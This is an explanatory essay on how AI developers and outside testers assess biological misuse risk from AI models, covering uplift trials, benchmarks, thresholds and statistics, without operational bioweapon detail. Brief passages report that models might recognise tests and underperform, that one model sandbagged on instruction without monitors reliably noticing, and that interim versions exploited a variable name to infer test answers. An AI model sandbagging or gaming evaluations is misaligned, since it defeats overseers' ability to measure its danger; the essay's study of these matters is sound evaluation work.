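# Staged assessment of biological misuse risk from AI models: access, uplift, pathway steps and the combination of evidence

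## What has to be shown before a model counts as a biological risk

Biological misuse assessments test whether an AI model would help someone cause mass harm with a pathogen. Developers run them before releasing a new system, and independent testers and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, run them too. Much of the present practice goes back to the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where 16 companies promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them. Nearly all the frameworks cover biological weapons, and they typically contain capability thresholds, which are levels of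 ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Somebody therefore has to decide whether each new model has reached the threshold.

Deciding whether a model counts as a biological risk usually starts with a test score. One such test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about laboratory troubleshooting. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites results in which the best model got 43.8% of the questions right, while virologists answering within their own areas got 22.1%. These scores alone do not show that harm to the public has become more likely.

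Several other things must be true before a model that answers test questions well counts as a biological risk. The people of concern must be able to get those answers from the version its developer sells or publishes. They must not already have had equally good help from a search engine, a textbook or an older model. And the lack of such help must have been what was stopping them, rather than, say, poor practical skills or having no laboratory. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) includes a table that illustrates the gap between test scores and uplift. It lists a model released in 2026 that scored about 52% on the virology test but whose biological uplift is given as "modest", though its developer still kept it in the "High" category.

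People who build and use these tests acknowledge the problem. SecureBio, which designs biosecurity evaluations, says in its *2025 in Review* that it plans to work on the link between model performance and real-world risk in 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for large AI developers, includes the same link among the open questions in its May 2025 *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*.

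### Access, uplift and pathway

One way to handle the gap is to split it into three stages and look for separate evidence at each.

At the access stage, the assessor examines exposure, which is how far a capability is available to users under a given form of release, after safeguards. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a spectrum that runs from systems for a company's internal use, through hosted products, to models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. After the weights are released, the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw the model. Intermediate options exist, such as access for vetted researchers only, but *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of when models should refuse biological requests, notes that most policies still assume a choice between public and private.

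The uplift stage compares what a person can do with the model to what the same person could do with other available tools. The improvement is the uplift, and the other tools, usually internet search, are the baseline. The choice of baseline can greatly affect the result. If assessors compare each new model with whatever is freely available that year, including last year's models, each step can look small while the total improvement since the starting point grows large. Some developers therefore fix the baseline at the tools of a past year. The Frontier Model Forum considers this reasonable but worries that a fixed year will prove too rigid in the long run, because the risk from other sources also changes.

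The pathway is the sequence of steps from intending harm to causing it. At this stage the assessor checks whether the model helps with the steps that hold attackers back, because even large uplift on an easy step changes little.

A model can look very different from one stage of the assessment to the next. Suppose a developer has two models. Anyone can use model A on a free website, and in a trial it cuts the time novices need to collect and summarise background reading from nine hours to two. Only staff at twelve vetted institutes can use model B. In its trial, novices try to fix a harmless laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, and 10 of every 100 succeed with only the internet, compared with 20 of every 100 who also have B.

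A saves everybody most of a working day, so it looks worse than B on uplift alone. That help is close to worthless on the pathway, because somebody who means to do harm and has a year for it loses little by reading for one more day. B makes a difference to ten people in a hundred, which a small trial could easily miss, but it helps at a point where most attempts would otherwise have ended. Restricted access keeps B harmless for now. If the developer published B's weights next month, B would become much more worrying than A without any test result having changed. An assessor who averaged the stages into one grade would misjudge both models.

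Studies can mix the stages by accident. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students worked with or without the language model GPT-4. The experts gained more from the model than the students did, though neither gain was statistically significant. But the experts also had a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the difference in access, and the trial's design gives no way to tell how much.

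*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides the problem differently, into what models can do, who might misuse them and under what conditions. These categories overlap with the three stages but do not treat the baseline separately. None of the three stages accounts for how many people would try to make a biological weapon. In *AI and Biorisk*, an analysis from late 2023, Batalis points out that a chatbot might draw in people who had assumed that such weapons were beyond their abilities, simply because it seems to make the work easier. An uplift trial cannot measure this effect because all its participants have already agreed to attempt the task.

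### The steps of the pathway

OpenAI's study divides the pathway into five stages. Broadly, ideation is choosing what to attempt, acquisition is getting what the attempt requires, magnification is producing more of the agent, formulation is putting it into a usable form, and release is the attack itself.

*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, instead makes one main division, between planning and design and physical execution. The planning and design phase ends with a detailed plan on a screen or in a notebook. In the physical phase, somebody obtains materials, handles them and produces the pathogen or toxin. Writers on AI often call the move from the first phase to the second the digital-to-physical transition.

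Every physical step has a planning side, and a model can be good at that side only. Taken together, the two schemes can mislead readers of test results, because they suggest that ideation is digital and the other four stages are physical. OpenAI's participants completed one research task for each of the five stages, in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and did no laboratory work. On the magnification and formulation tasks, access to the model brought the students up to the level of experts who had only the internet, but this improvement was in their written answers. OpenAI states explicitly that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat and that the study did not test physical construction.

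Chan and colleagues propose that future evaluations measure five things separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. This list seems more useful for designing a test because it divides the work by kind rather than by place in the sequence. It also fits the caution in Batalis's report that real projects backtrack and repeat steps. An ability to troubleshoot could matter at many points if it carried over to laboratory work. Even so, an attacker has to get through every step, and the chances of success at each step multiply, so a model that doubles the chance at one step may only double a very small overall chance of success.

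### Who is attempting what

Uplift is always relative to who is using the model. The least skilled user in most assessments is the novice, who has some basic scientific training but no specialist skill, though the exact limits vary between studies. The next levels are trained individuals, such as a working laboratory biologist, then expert teams that can pool skills and equipment, and finally states.

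The Frontier Model Forum found full consensus among its members only on the need to measure uplift for low-skilled actors. Starting there makes sense because novices vastly outnumber virologists, so even a slight rise in what they can do might matter. Chan and colleagues suggest, however, that users with basic university-level training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. On their account, specialists mainly gain speed and breadth, since they already have the basic competence. States gain less in relative terms for the same reason, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff and advanced facilities. Insiders can have any level of skill, but their legitimate access to a laboratory can let them get around checks on identity and authorisation, which makes safeguards on the model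 less effective.

Zhang argues that developers often leave assumptions of this kind unstated, and proposes that they describe the attacker before testing begins, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. Zhang's description has six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Time is easy to overlook, but a test that gives participants an afternoon models a different attacker from one that gives the same people months.

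It also matters whether the attacker is trying to make a known threat or a novel one. A known threat already exists in nature or in the scientific record, while a novel threat has been designed or altered to have properties that no existing agent has. OpenAI separated the two as increased access and increased novelty, respectively, and designed its study around access. A newer brief, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), uses the corresponding terms lowering the barriers to entry and raising the ceiling of harm.

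Novices are usually paired with known threats and experts with novel ones because, according to Batalis, information on existing pathogens is plentiful, whereas designing something new takes a deeper understanding of virology, immunology and experimental work. The pairing also affects how testers can measure uplift. For a known threat, they can write a marking scheme in advance and compare people with the internet to people with the model. For a novel threat, no correct answer exists yet, so they have to rely on specialists' opinion of whether a design would work, or on harmless substitutes. SecureBio considers uplift beyond the level of existing experts the hardest of its hard cases.

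### Kinds of evidence

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues list three types of evaluation: automated tasks, red-teaming and human uplift studies. It helps here to divide these a little more finely and to add expert elicitation, which does not involve testing a model.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a known marking scheme. They are cheap to run, and testers can repeat them on every new model. Their weakness is that they can become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. The RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although a harder group still separates models. It also found that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks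 that theory links to real-world risk.

In expert probing, specialists question a model freely and judge whether its help goes beyond what they would expect from a competent colleague or a good library. They can follow up on surprising answers, which a fixed test does not allow. But another specialist might well reach a different conclusion, and outsiders can rarely check the transcript.

Red-team exercises go further by having people play an attacker and work towards a whole plan, which specialists then rate for viability. In an early exercise, RAND compared plans that teams made with and without a language model.

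An uplift trial is a controlled comparison of people who have the model with people who have only the baseline. Random assignment makes a difference between the groups hard to attribute to anything but the model. Trials need many participants to detect a modest effect, which is expensive when the participants need vetting and the material is sensitive.

In laboratory studies, participants do physical work on safe stand-ins for the steps of concern instead of writing answers. This can show whether a model's advice still helps when the work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. The studies are slow. The 153-participant trial that Chan and colleagues review used models from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since.

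The last method, expert elicitation, is a structured way to get probability estimates from specialists. It can estimate the harm itself, whereas the other methods produce a score or a difference between groups. The estimate can be no better than the specialists' judgement, and there are very few real attacks to check it against.

Different methods suit different points on the pathway. The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks and representative laboratory tasks to test whether a model can carry out biological research by itself, red-teaming with specialists to test whether it can generate ideas, and uplift studies to test whether it helps non-experts troubleshoot. It also wants developers to base their decisions on the accumulated evidence, but concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks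 of AI Agents* that what a result means depends on design choices that testers often leave implicit or document poorly.

A more basic disagreement is about what a low score shows. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. Developers have often relied on nearly the reverse, in the form of rule-out tests, where a low score would show that a model is not dangerous but a high score does not show that it is. This is reasonable enough, since a model that fails simple questions about virology is unlikely to guide anyone through laboratory work, while a model that passes them might still be useless there. But the low score has to reflect the model's real ability, and a tester may have drawn out too little of it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*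 adds that a model might recognise an uplift trial as a test and underperform.

The argument has lost some of its practical force because low scores have become rare among frontier models. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. Those results fall far short of showing that the models would give such help.

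### General models and biological design tools

Most of this evidence concerns chatbots, which answer in ordinary language, and agents, which are built on the same general models and can plan, use software and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. A biological design tool is a specialised AI model that predicts or designs biological molecules or sequences. A chatbot can explain, summarise and troubleshoot, whereas a design tool typically outputs a structure, sequence or prediction that means little to someone who cannot interpret it.

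The two types therefore look different at each stage. Access to many design tools is unrestricted. In a survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The uplift has gone mainly to experts. Batalis judged in 2023 that novices were unlikely to use such tools successfully, since they would need biological and programming knowledge to set one up and laboratory skill to test its output. At the pathway stage, a design is a digital prediction until someone builds it, and it may not work. Chan and colleagues also warn against assuming that a new sequence is dangerous. Designing a working protein is different from designing an organism with hazardous properties, and as of September 2026 they knew of no published study in which AI had designed a novel human pathogen from end to end with experimental confirmation.

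Batalis wrote that this assessment would change if a chatbot could choose a design tool, run it and translate the results into plain language. That has partly happened. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can manage initial interactions with these tools, which could lower the expertise that a user needs. This is still short of useful design, for which the RAND team recommends targeted tests next. But the result already weakens any assessment that examines the chatbot and the design tool separately. Frontier Model Forum now recommends testing them in combination, because the pair may have capabilities that neither has alone.

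### Four views of how to assess

People who accept all of this still disagree about where the burden of proof should lie, and four views have formed.

Large developers mostly take a precautionary view. They run tests of increasing difficulty and cost, and apply safeguards once they can no longer rule the danger out. The open question is whether failing to rule it out is reason enough to act. On the comparative view, a worrying score counts for little until people with the model do measurably better than people with only the baseline. People disagree about whether such a difference exists and whether an affordable trial would detect it. Supporters of risk estimation, including Raman and colleagues and Stelling and colleagues, regard capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and want thresholds based on the likelihood and severity of harm. It is unclear whether anyone can estimate these confidently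 enough to base decisions on them. The barriers-first view, for which *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) is a main source, starts from the whole chain of materials, skills and facilities that an attack requires. Its central question is whether AI lowers the physical barriers in that chain or mostly helps with the reading and planning that come before them.

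## Escalating tests and precautionary thresholds

Large AI developers mostly take a precautionary approach. They start with question sets that a computer can run and grade, then turn to specialists, human trials and laboratory studies if the cheaper tests don't establish whether the model is dangerous. If this is still uncertain by the release date, they apply the stronger safeguards anyway.

The best argument for this approach compares the expected losses from two possible mistakes, restricting a safe model and failing to restrict a dangerous one. Let p be the probability that a model really would help someone cause mass harm, L the expected loss if it would and has no safeguards, e the share of that loss that safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards, including the value of the legitimate research they obstruct. Safeguards are worth having when p × e × L is greater than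 C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (e × L). If, for illustration, L is a thousand times C and safeguards would prevent half the loss, the break-even probability is 0.2%. Even if L were only fifty times C, it would be 4%. A developer whose model outscores most virologists on laboratory questions can hardly claim that p is below 0.2%, so under the first assumption it should adopt the safeguards even if it doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. Unnecessary safeguards are also easier to undo than an attack, because a developer can later relax them on a hosted model.

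The order of the tests also saves money, because an expensive human trial would be wasted on a model that already fails the cheap questions.

### From a cheap comparison to a decision

The simplest check is whether the new model is more capable than one the developer has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is a developer's report of its tests at release) states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the strongest model the company then offered to the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 likewise states that the model is less capable than the company's larger ones. In such cases the developer can largely carry over its earlier conclusion and safeguards. If the new model is clearly more capable, the developer must do more. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the card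 for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic must discuss how a "significantly more capable" model affects its previous Risk Report, which covers all its models together. This comparison of overall capability relies on biological ability rising and falling with general ability. That is probably true most of the time, but a developer could train a smaller model heavily on biology.

Automated benchmarks come next and serve as rule-out tests. If a model falls well short on them, the developer can release it without special biological safeguards, while a model that does well moves on to the more resource-intensive steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a detailed example for the company's newest flagship model. OpenAI assumes that laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for a novice, and runs four tests of it. It bases the threshold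 for each test on human experts, using their 80th-percentile score for three of the four.

| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Troubleshooting of published procedures | 108 | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
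| Troubleshooting of unpublished procedures | 156 | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra refuses some questions it could answer, so its raw score understates its ability. In the last column, OpenAI therefore counts every refusal as correct to get a deliberately high estimate. On the tacit knowledge test, the raw score is below the mark and the adjusted score is above it. The two figures imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Excluding the refused questions would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the mark, so the result does not depend on counting refusals as correct.

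Astra therefore passed three of the four marks, and OpenAI decided to treat it as having reached the company's High threshold despite its low score on published procedures. One failed test can rule out the danger if it shows that the model cannot supply a skill an attacker must have. But Astra did better than most experts on unpublished procedures, which OpenAI designed to depend more on experience, so its low score on the published ones probably does not mean that it lacks such a skill.

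When benchmarks don't settle whether a model is dangerous, specialists can probe it or work with it as a red team. Their findings can still rule out that the model has reached a threshold if they identify a weakness that would stop an attacker who relied on it. If they find no such weakness, the developer has only their opinion that the help looks real, and needs an uplift trial or a laboratory study to find out whether people do better with the model.

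Trials are the only step that could plausibly reverse a precautionary decision to apply safeguards. A large, well-run trial would justify lifting them if the model made almost no difference, and would replace precaution with a finding of risk if the model made a big difference. OpenAI says further laboratory studies may change its conclusion about Astra, which leaves the first possibility open. A small trial with an unclear result supports neither conclusion, so the developer keeps its safeguards in place.

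For this reason, developers write in most announcements that they "treat" a model as having reached a threshold. This is a decision about safeguards, and it can be right even if the model would not help anyone.

### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two levels, which roughly correspond. Anthropic's CB-1 (the letters stand for chemical and biological) concerns existing weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to create, obtain and deploy them. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and well-resourced teams that lack the rare experts needed to develop them. A model reaches it if it could stand in for those experts or greatly speed up their work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel weapons, so verdicts from before and after that change may not be based on quite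 the same threshold.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can either help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat or complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. An uplift trial would be the wrong test for the second Critical condition because no human expert is involved.

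Neither company specifies a baseline in these short formulations. "Significantly help" and "meaningful assistance" both imply a comparison, but it has to be defined in the tests. OpenAI's benchmarks compare models with experts, although the threshold is about novices. A model might outperform trained scientists at written troubleshooting even though a novice who followed its advice made no progress.

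Google DeepMind has a single threshold for this kind of misuse, called CBRN uplift level 1 after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares the company's wording for cyberattacks with OpenAI's, which is where their approaches are easiest to compare. Google DeepMind considers whether a model adds expected harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI, whereas OpenAI considers what the model can do, without specifying a comparison. A model can therefore meet OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's. A baseline without generative AI also has the advantage that it does not rise with each year's releases. CBRN uplift level 1 also concerns improvement, as its name suggests, so a developer cannot tell from a benchmark score alone whether a model has reached it.

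Terms such as "severe" and "highly dangerous" are imprecise unless they are defined. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which contains the High and Critical levels, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Laws in California and New York use much lower thresholds. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, they define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage.

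### The newest models

Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, has CB-1 status but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the biological tests and did not improve on several weaknesses that had been disqualifying in that model. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human expertise. The company is again using rule-out reasoning, this time for the higher threshold. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

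Mythos 5 seems to be only slightly below the higher threshold, CB-2. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it officially concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

OpenAI reached a similar verdict on Astra, rating it High but not Critical in biology. It tests for the Critical level with four prediction tasks on low-risk stand-ins, such as predicting how altered proteins behave or how a virus and its host evolve together. Three of the tasks are new and use unpublished laboratory data, so the model cannot have seen the answers. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra trained to help without refusing, because the normal version declines much of this work.

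Astra missed all four marks, mostly by a wide margin. Its best scores were 0.40 against a mark of 0.60 on one protein task and 0.45 against 0.75 on the virus–host task. On the fourth test, where lower is better, its best score was 12.58 against a mark of 9.40. It came closest on the other protein task, scoring 0.528 against 0.600, but this was no improvement on the 0.529 scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship.

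The thresholds are less certain than the scores. OpenAI says thresholds for the three new tasks are difficult to set, and it based its preliminary values on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. One of the tests that these tasks replace also had a flaw. The model was supposed to pick out the working proteins from five candidates without knowing how many worked, but some interim versions inferred from a variable name in the test environment that the number was one.

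An outside group, SecureBio, also assessed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release, and it publishes its reports separately from the developers' own. OpenAI reproduces SecureBio's scores for Sol and its successor, Astra. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, Sol scored 66.5% and Astra 65.9%. On another SecureBio benchmark, WCB, Astra scored 61.6%, down from Sol's 67.6%. But when the models had to rebuild published biological AI models from the papers describing them, Sol reached 69% of the original performance and the unrestricted version of Astra reached 83%. That task set has only six items, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests that the models' written knowledge has levelled off on these tests while their ability to carry out computational work has kept rising, which question sets alone would not have shown.

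Unlike OpenAI, SecureBio excludes refused questions from its scores. In its evaluation, Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Recalculating OpenAI's own result in the same way gives about 60%. The two scores are close enough to suggest that OpenAI marked the test soundly, but they do not show how useful the test is.

### Claude Opus 4 and the trials after it

Claude Opus 4 is still the clearest example of the approach under pressure. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to withhold certain models until it had safety measures that could contain them. Perrigo (2025), reporting for *TIME*, described the model's launch on 22 May 2025 as the first real test of that policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the magazine that in internal tests the model had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons.

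Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 covers the whole sequence of tests, including knowledge questions, long written virology tasks, computational biology, expert red-teaming, and uplift trials on acquiring and planning a weapon. Anthropic used two AI Safety Levels at the time, ASL-3 and ASL-4, with the higher level requiring stronger protection. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out uplift at the ASL-3 level, so it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without claiming that the model had reached that level. The following month, OpenAI executives said they expected their upcoming models to reach the company's own high-risk class (Fortune, 2025).

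Later trials did little to settle the matter. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives an uplift of 1.82 times for Opus 4 and 1.97 times for its successor, Opus 4.5, against a threshold of 2 times. Readers need the number of participants and the spread of their scores to judge whether the newer model really helped more and whether both models were below the threshold.

Suppose each group had 10 people, the internet-only group averaged 30 points out of 100, and scores within each group had a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% range around 1.82 would run from about 1.3 to 2.6, and the range around 1.97 from about 1.4 to 2.8. The two results would be indistinguishable, and the true uplift could be 2 or more for either model. To tell 1.82 from 1.97 with any confidence, a trial would need almost 90 people in each group if both models shared one comparison group, and almost 400 if they did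 not. To show that a measured uplift of 1.97 was below 2, it would need several thousand in each group. Few developers are likely to run a biological uplift trial of that size, so a difference of 0.15 between two such ratios probably provides no useful information about the models.

A ratio also leaves out the starting score. Participants who go from 5 points to 10 and participants who go from 40 to 80 have both doubled their score, but only the second group has come close to finishing the task. Even two trials of the same model are hard to compare if the tasks or the marking differ.

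Anthropic did not need precise trials to justify its safeguards, since an uplift somewhere between 1.3 and 2.8 is enough reason for caution. It would need far better trials to justify removing the safeguards.

### Permanent precaution

Once every new flagship passes a rule-out test, running the test no longer changes the developer's estimate of p. OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests on which Astra exceeded the High mark are saturated or close to it, and it may retire both. The tally would then change from three out of four to one out of two, even though the model would be the same. OpenAI would presumably not relax its safeguards for that reason, which shows that the decision is only loosely connected to the tally.

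Critics can fairly object that this turns a temporary measure into a permanent one. Opus 5.5 also came out under precautionary safeguards, sixteen months after Opus 4, and such safeguards can seriously hinder biologists with harmless questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Fable 5 by about 85% because too many of the blocks were false alarms. It kept its restrictions on dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology.

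The best reply comes from the same episode, in which Anthropic narrowed the safeguards without first proving the model safe or changing its status. Precautions can therefore be relaxed in part. In the earlier inequality, the developer could not lower p, but it could lower C by blocking less harmless research. This answers the complaint about burden better than the complaint about evidence, because only large trials, which hardly anyone runs, can bring the threshold back down.

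The higher thresholds draw the opposite criticism. gentic.news, a news site, argues that the gap between what tests measure and what the CB-2 threshold describes biases the verdict towards "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would correct this. The argument has some merit. Anthropic treats an open question at CB-1 as a yes, but at CB-2 it looks for weaknesses in the model, finds some and concludes that the threshold has not been crossed, even when it admits that the judgement is close. The bias does less damage than it might, because Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Fable 5 despite the negative verdict. But it makes the quality of the negative evidence important, and that evidence is fairly thin for the latest models. The verdict on Mythos 5.1 rested mainly on red-teaming that may have involved fewer than ten experts.

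Low scores can also result from weak testing. In one automated design task, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two hours and a million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), which would cost a customer about $50. The human participants had two to three hours, and that much specialist labour costs several times as much. The model might have scored higher with a larger budget. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound for similar reasons. It also found that Astra could deliberately underperform when instructed to, without monitors reliably noticing.

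The difficulty lies partly in the idea of a threshold. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* contrasts biology with cyberattacks, where a model can find and exploit a flaw entirely by computer. Because biological harm requires physical work, SecureBio expects dangerous ability to emerge along a spectrum of uplift, with no single clear line. Anthropic's policy has moved in the same direction. The version adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, as *Section 2* explains.

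That describes the evidence more honestly, but it makes the developer harder to hold to account. An outsider can check whether a score passed a published threshold, whereas an overall assessment gives the developer more room to reach the answer it prefers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that if nobody can compare or audit thresholds, a company can defend almost any release as consistent with its promises, and its competitors come under pressure to match it. The paper proposes a common minimum expressed in expected harm, but concludes that the evidence in biology is too thin to support a number. The field therefore has no quantitative replacement yet for thresholds that nobody can place precisely.

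### Who marks the tests

Developers choose and run the tests, set the thresholds and announce the conclusions while preparing to sell the models. Outside testing often covers less than readers assume. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had 10 business days to test Opus 5.5's capabilities before its release. It examined only whether the model would accelerate AI research, and it specifies that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of biological risk for Mythos 5.1, although it had given other evaluators access to assess other kinds of risk.

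OpenAI went further with Astra by giving SecureBio both a normal version and one that did not refuse. SecureBio requests such access to learn what a model could do if somebody got past the safeguards. It also keeps some tasks entirely private and compares results on these with results on the tasks it shares, which would reveal whether a model had been trained on the answers. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report but cannot delete unfavourable findings. For some projects it asks the developer to cover its costs, but the terms never depend on the result.

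These rules protect the analysis once a developer has given SecureBio access, but they cannot compel a developer to give it. SecureBio points out that access varies between companies, that the companies often define the scope of the tests and that nothing requires them to act on the findings. It would like the United States government to require independent biological testing of any model the government buys or deploys, and to give some legal protection to developers who submit to testing and fix the problems it finds.

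A more modest remedy is to require developers to explain how they tested their models and reached their conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard developed after consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Developers using its checklist report what threat a test is relevant to and which results would rule a capability in or out. They also report the number of questions, who wrote the marking scheme, which version of the model they tested and which safeguards were on. The checklist also covers the people used for any human comparison, the uncertainty of the scores, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

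Small omissions can lead readers to misinterpret a result. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI converted a public multiple-choice test into an open-ended one for an earlier model, o3. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers who know only the public version would misread the score unless the change is well documented. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes the conversion, the number of questions and the 19 scientists who provided the comparison. Details like these also let readers recalculate the tacit knowledge score without the refused questions.

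Fully documenting a test of dangerous knowledge would spread some of that knowledge. STREAM therefore lets developers withhold sensitive details from the public, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

The standard covers only reporting, not test quality, so a developer could comply fully while using a saturated benchmark. Its item on falsification would probably do the most to constrain a precautionary verdict. Under it, developers should state what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong and whether they wrote this down in advance. OpenAI's remark that laboratory studies may change its view of Astra only partly meets this requirement, because OpenAI does not specify how small the uplift would have to be for it to drop the High classification.

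## Comparing people with and without the model on planning tasks

A developer following McCaslin and colleagues' approach to falsification would state in advance how small an uplift would change its conclusion. On the comparative view, that commitment is the core of the assessment. A claim of uplift is a claim about cause and effect, which a score on virology questions cannot establish because nobody used the model to do anything. To test the claim, researchers need a group without the model, a clear idea of whom the participants represent, and a rule for what size of difference matters. They have mostly used planning tasks, in which participants write out how they would carry out an attack without handling anything dangerous.

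### What the comparison requires

Suppose a novice writes a plan and experts mark it out of ten. Let Y₁ be the novice's mark with the model and Y₀ the mark with only the baseline. The uplift for this person is Y₁ − Y₀, but nobody can observe both marks, because a person can write the plan for the first time only once. Researchers therefore estimate the average uplift across participants. If a coin toss decides who gets the model, the two groups should be alike on average in knowledge, effort and everything else, so the difference between their mean marks estimates the average of Y₁ − Y₀. If participants chose for themselves, the most capable computer users might all pick the model, and their plans might be better because of their skill rather than the model.

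The result holds only for the kind of people, task and model in the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts standards from medicine, economics and psychology, offers a template for reporting it. Researchers should be able to say that access to a given model changed an outcome by a certain amount, within a certain margin, for a given population and task, compared with a stated alternative over a stated period. The claim "the model gives novices uplift" omits most of these details.

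The people who mark the plans should not know which participants had the model, a precaution called blinding. An expert who expects AI to help may read a vague paragraph more generously when told that a chatbot contributed to it. Blinding works only if the markers cannot tell from the plans themselves who had the model.

Even with random assignment and blind marking, luck can make the groups differ. Researchers usually report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect, and by convention call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Statistical significance doesn't measure the size of the gain. In a trial with 50,000 people, a gain of a twentieth of a mark could be statistically significant and still be useless to an attacker. Practical significance is a separate judgement about how large a gain would matter. Raman and colleagues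 similarly advise assessors to distinguish "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk against a suitable base case.

The more measures a study tests, the more likely it is to find a gain by chance. If a model gives no real help, a study that tests 20 independent measures, each at the 0.05 level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.0025, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5% but makes real gains harder to detect. Researchers should choose the measures, the correction and the smallest gain that matters before they see any data. Otherwise they can, even in good faith, choose the analysis that supports the decision they prefer.

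*Principles and Guidelines* goes further and recommends requiring p below 0.005 before claiming a new effect of AI, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. This threshold is sensible for a researcher claiming that a model helps, but it is a poor standard for a developer claiming that a model does not, because a stricter threshold makes it easier for a dangerous model to pass with "no significant uplift". To claim the absence of material uplift, a developer should have to show that the whole plausible range of the effect lies below the smallest gain that matters. Few published studies of biological planning are large enough to show this.

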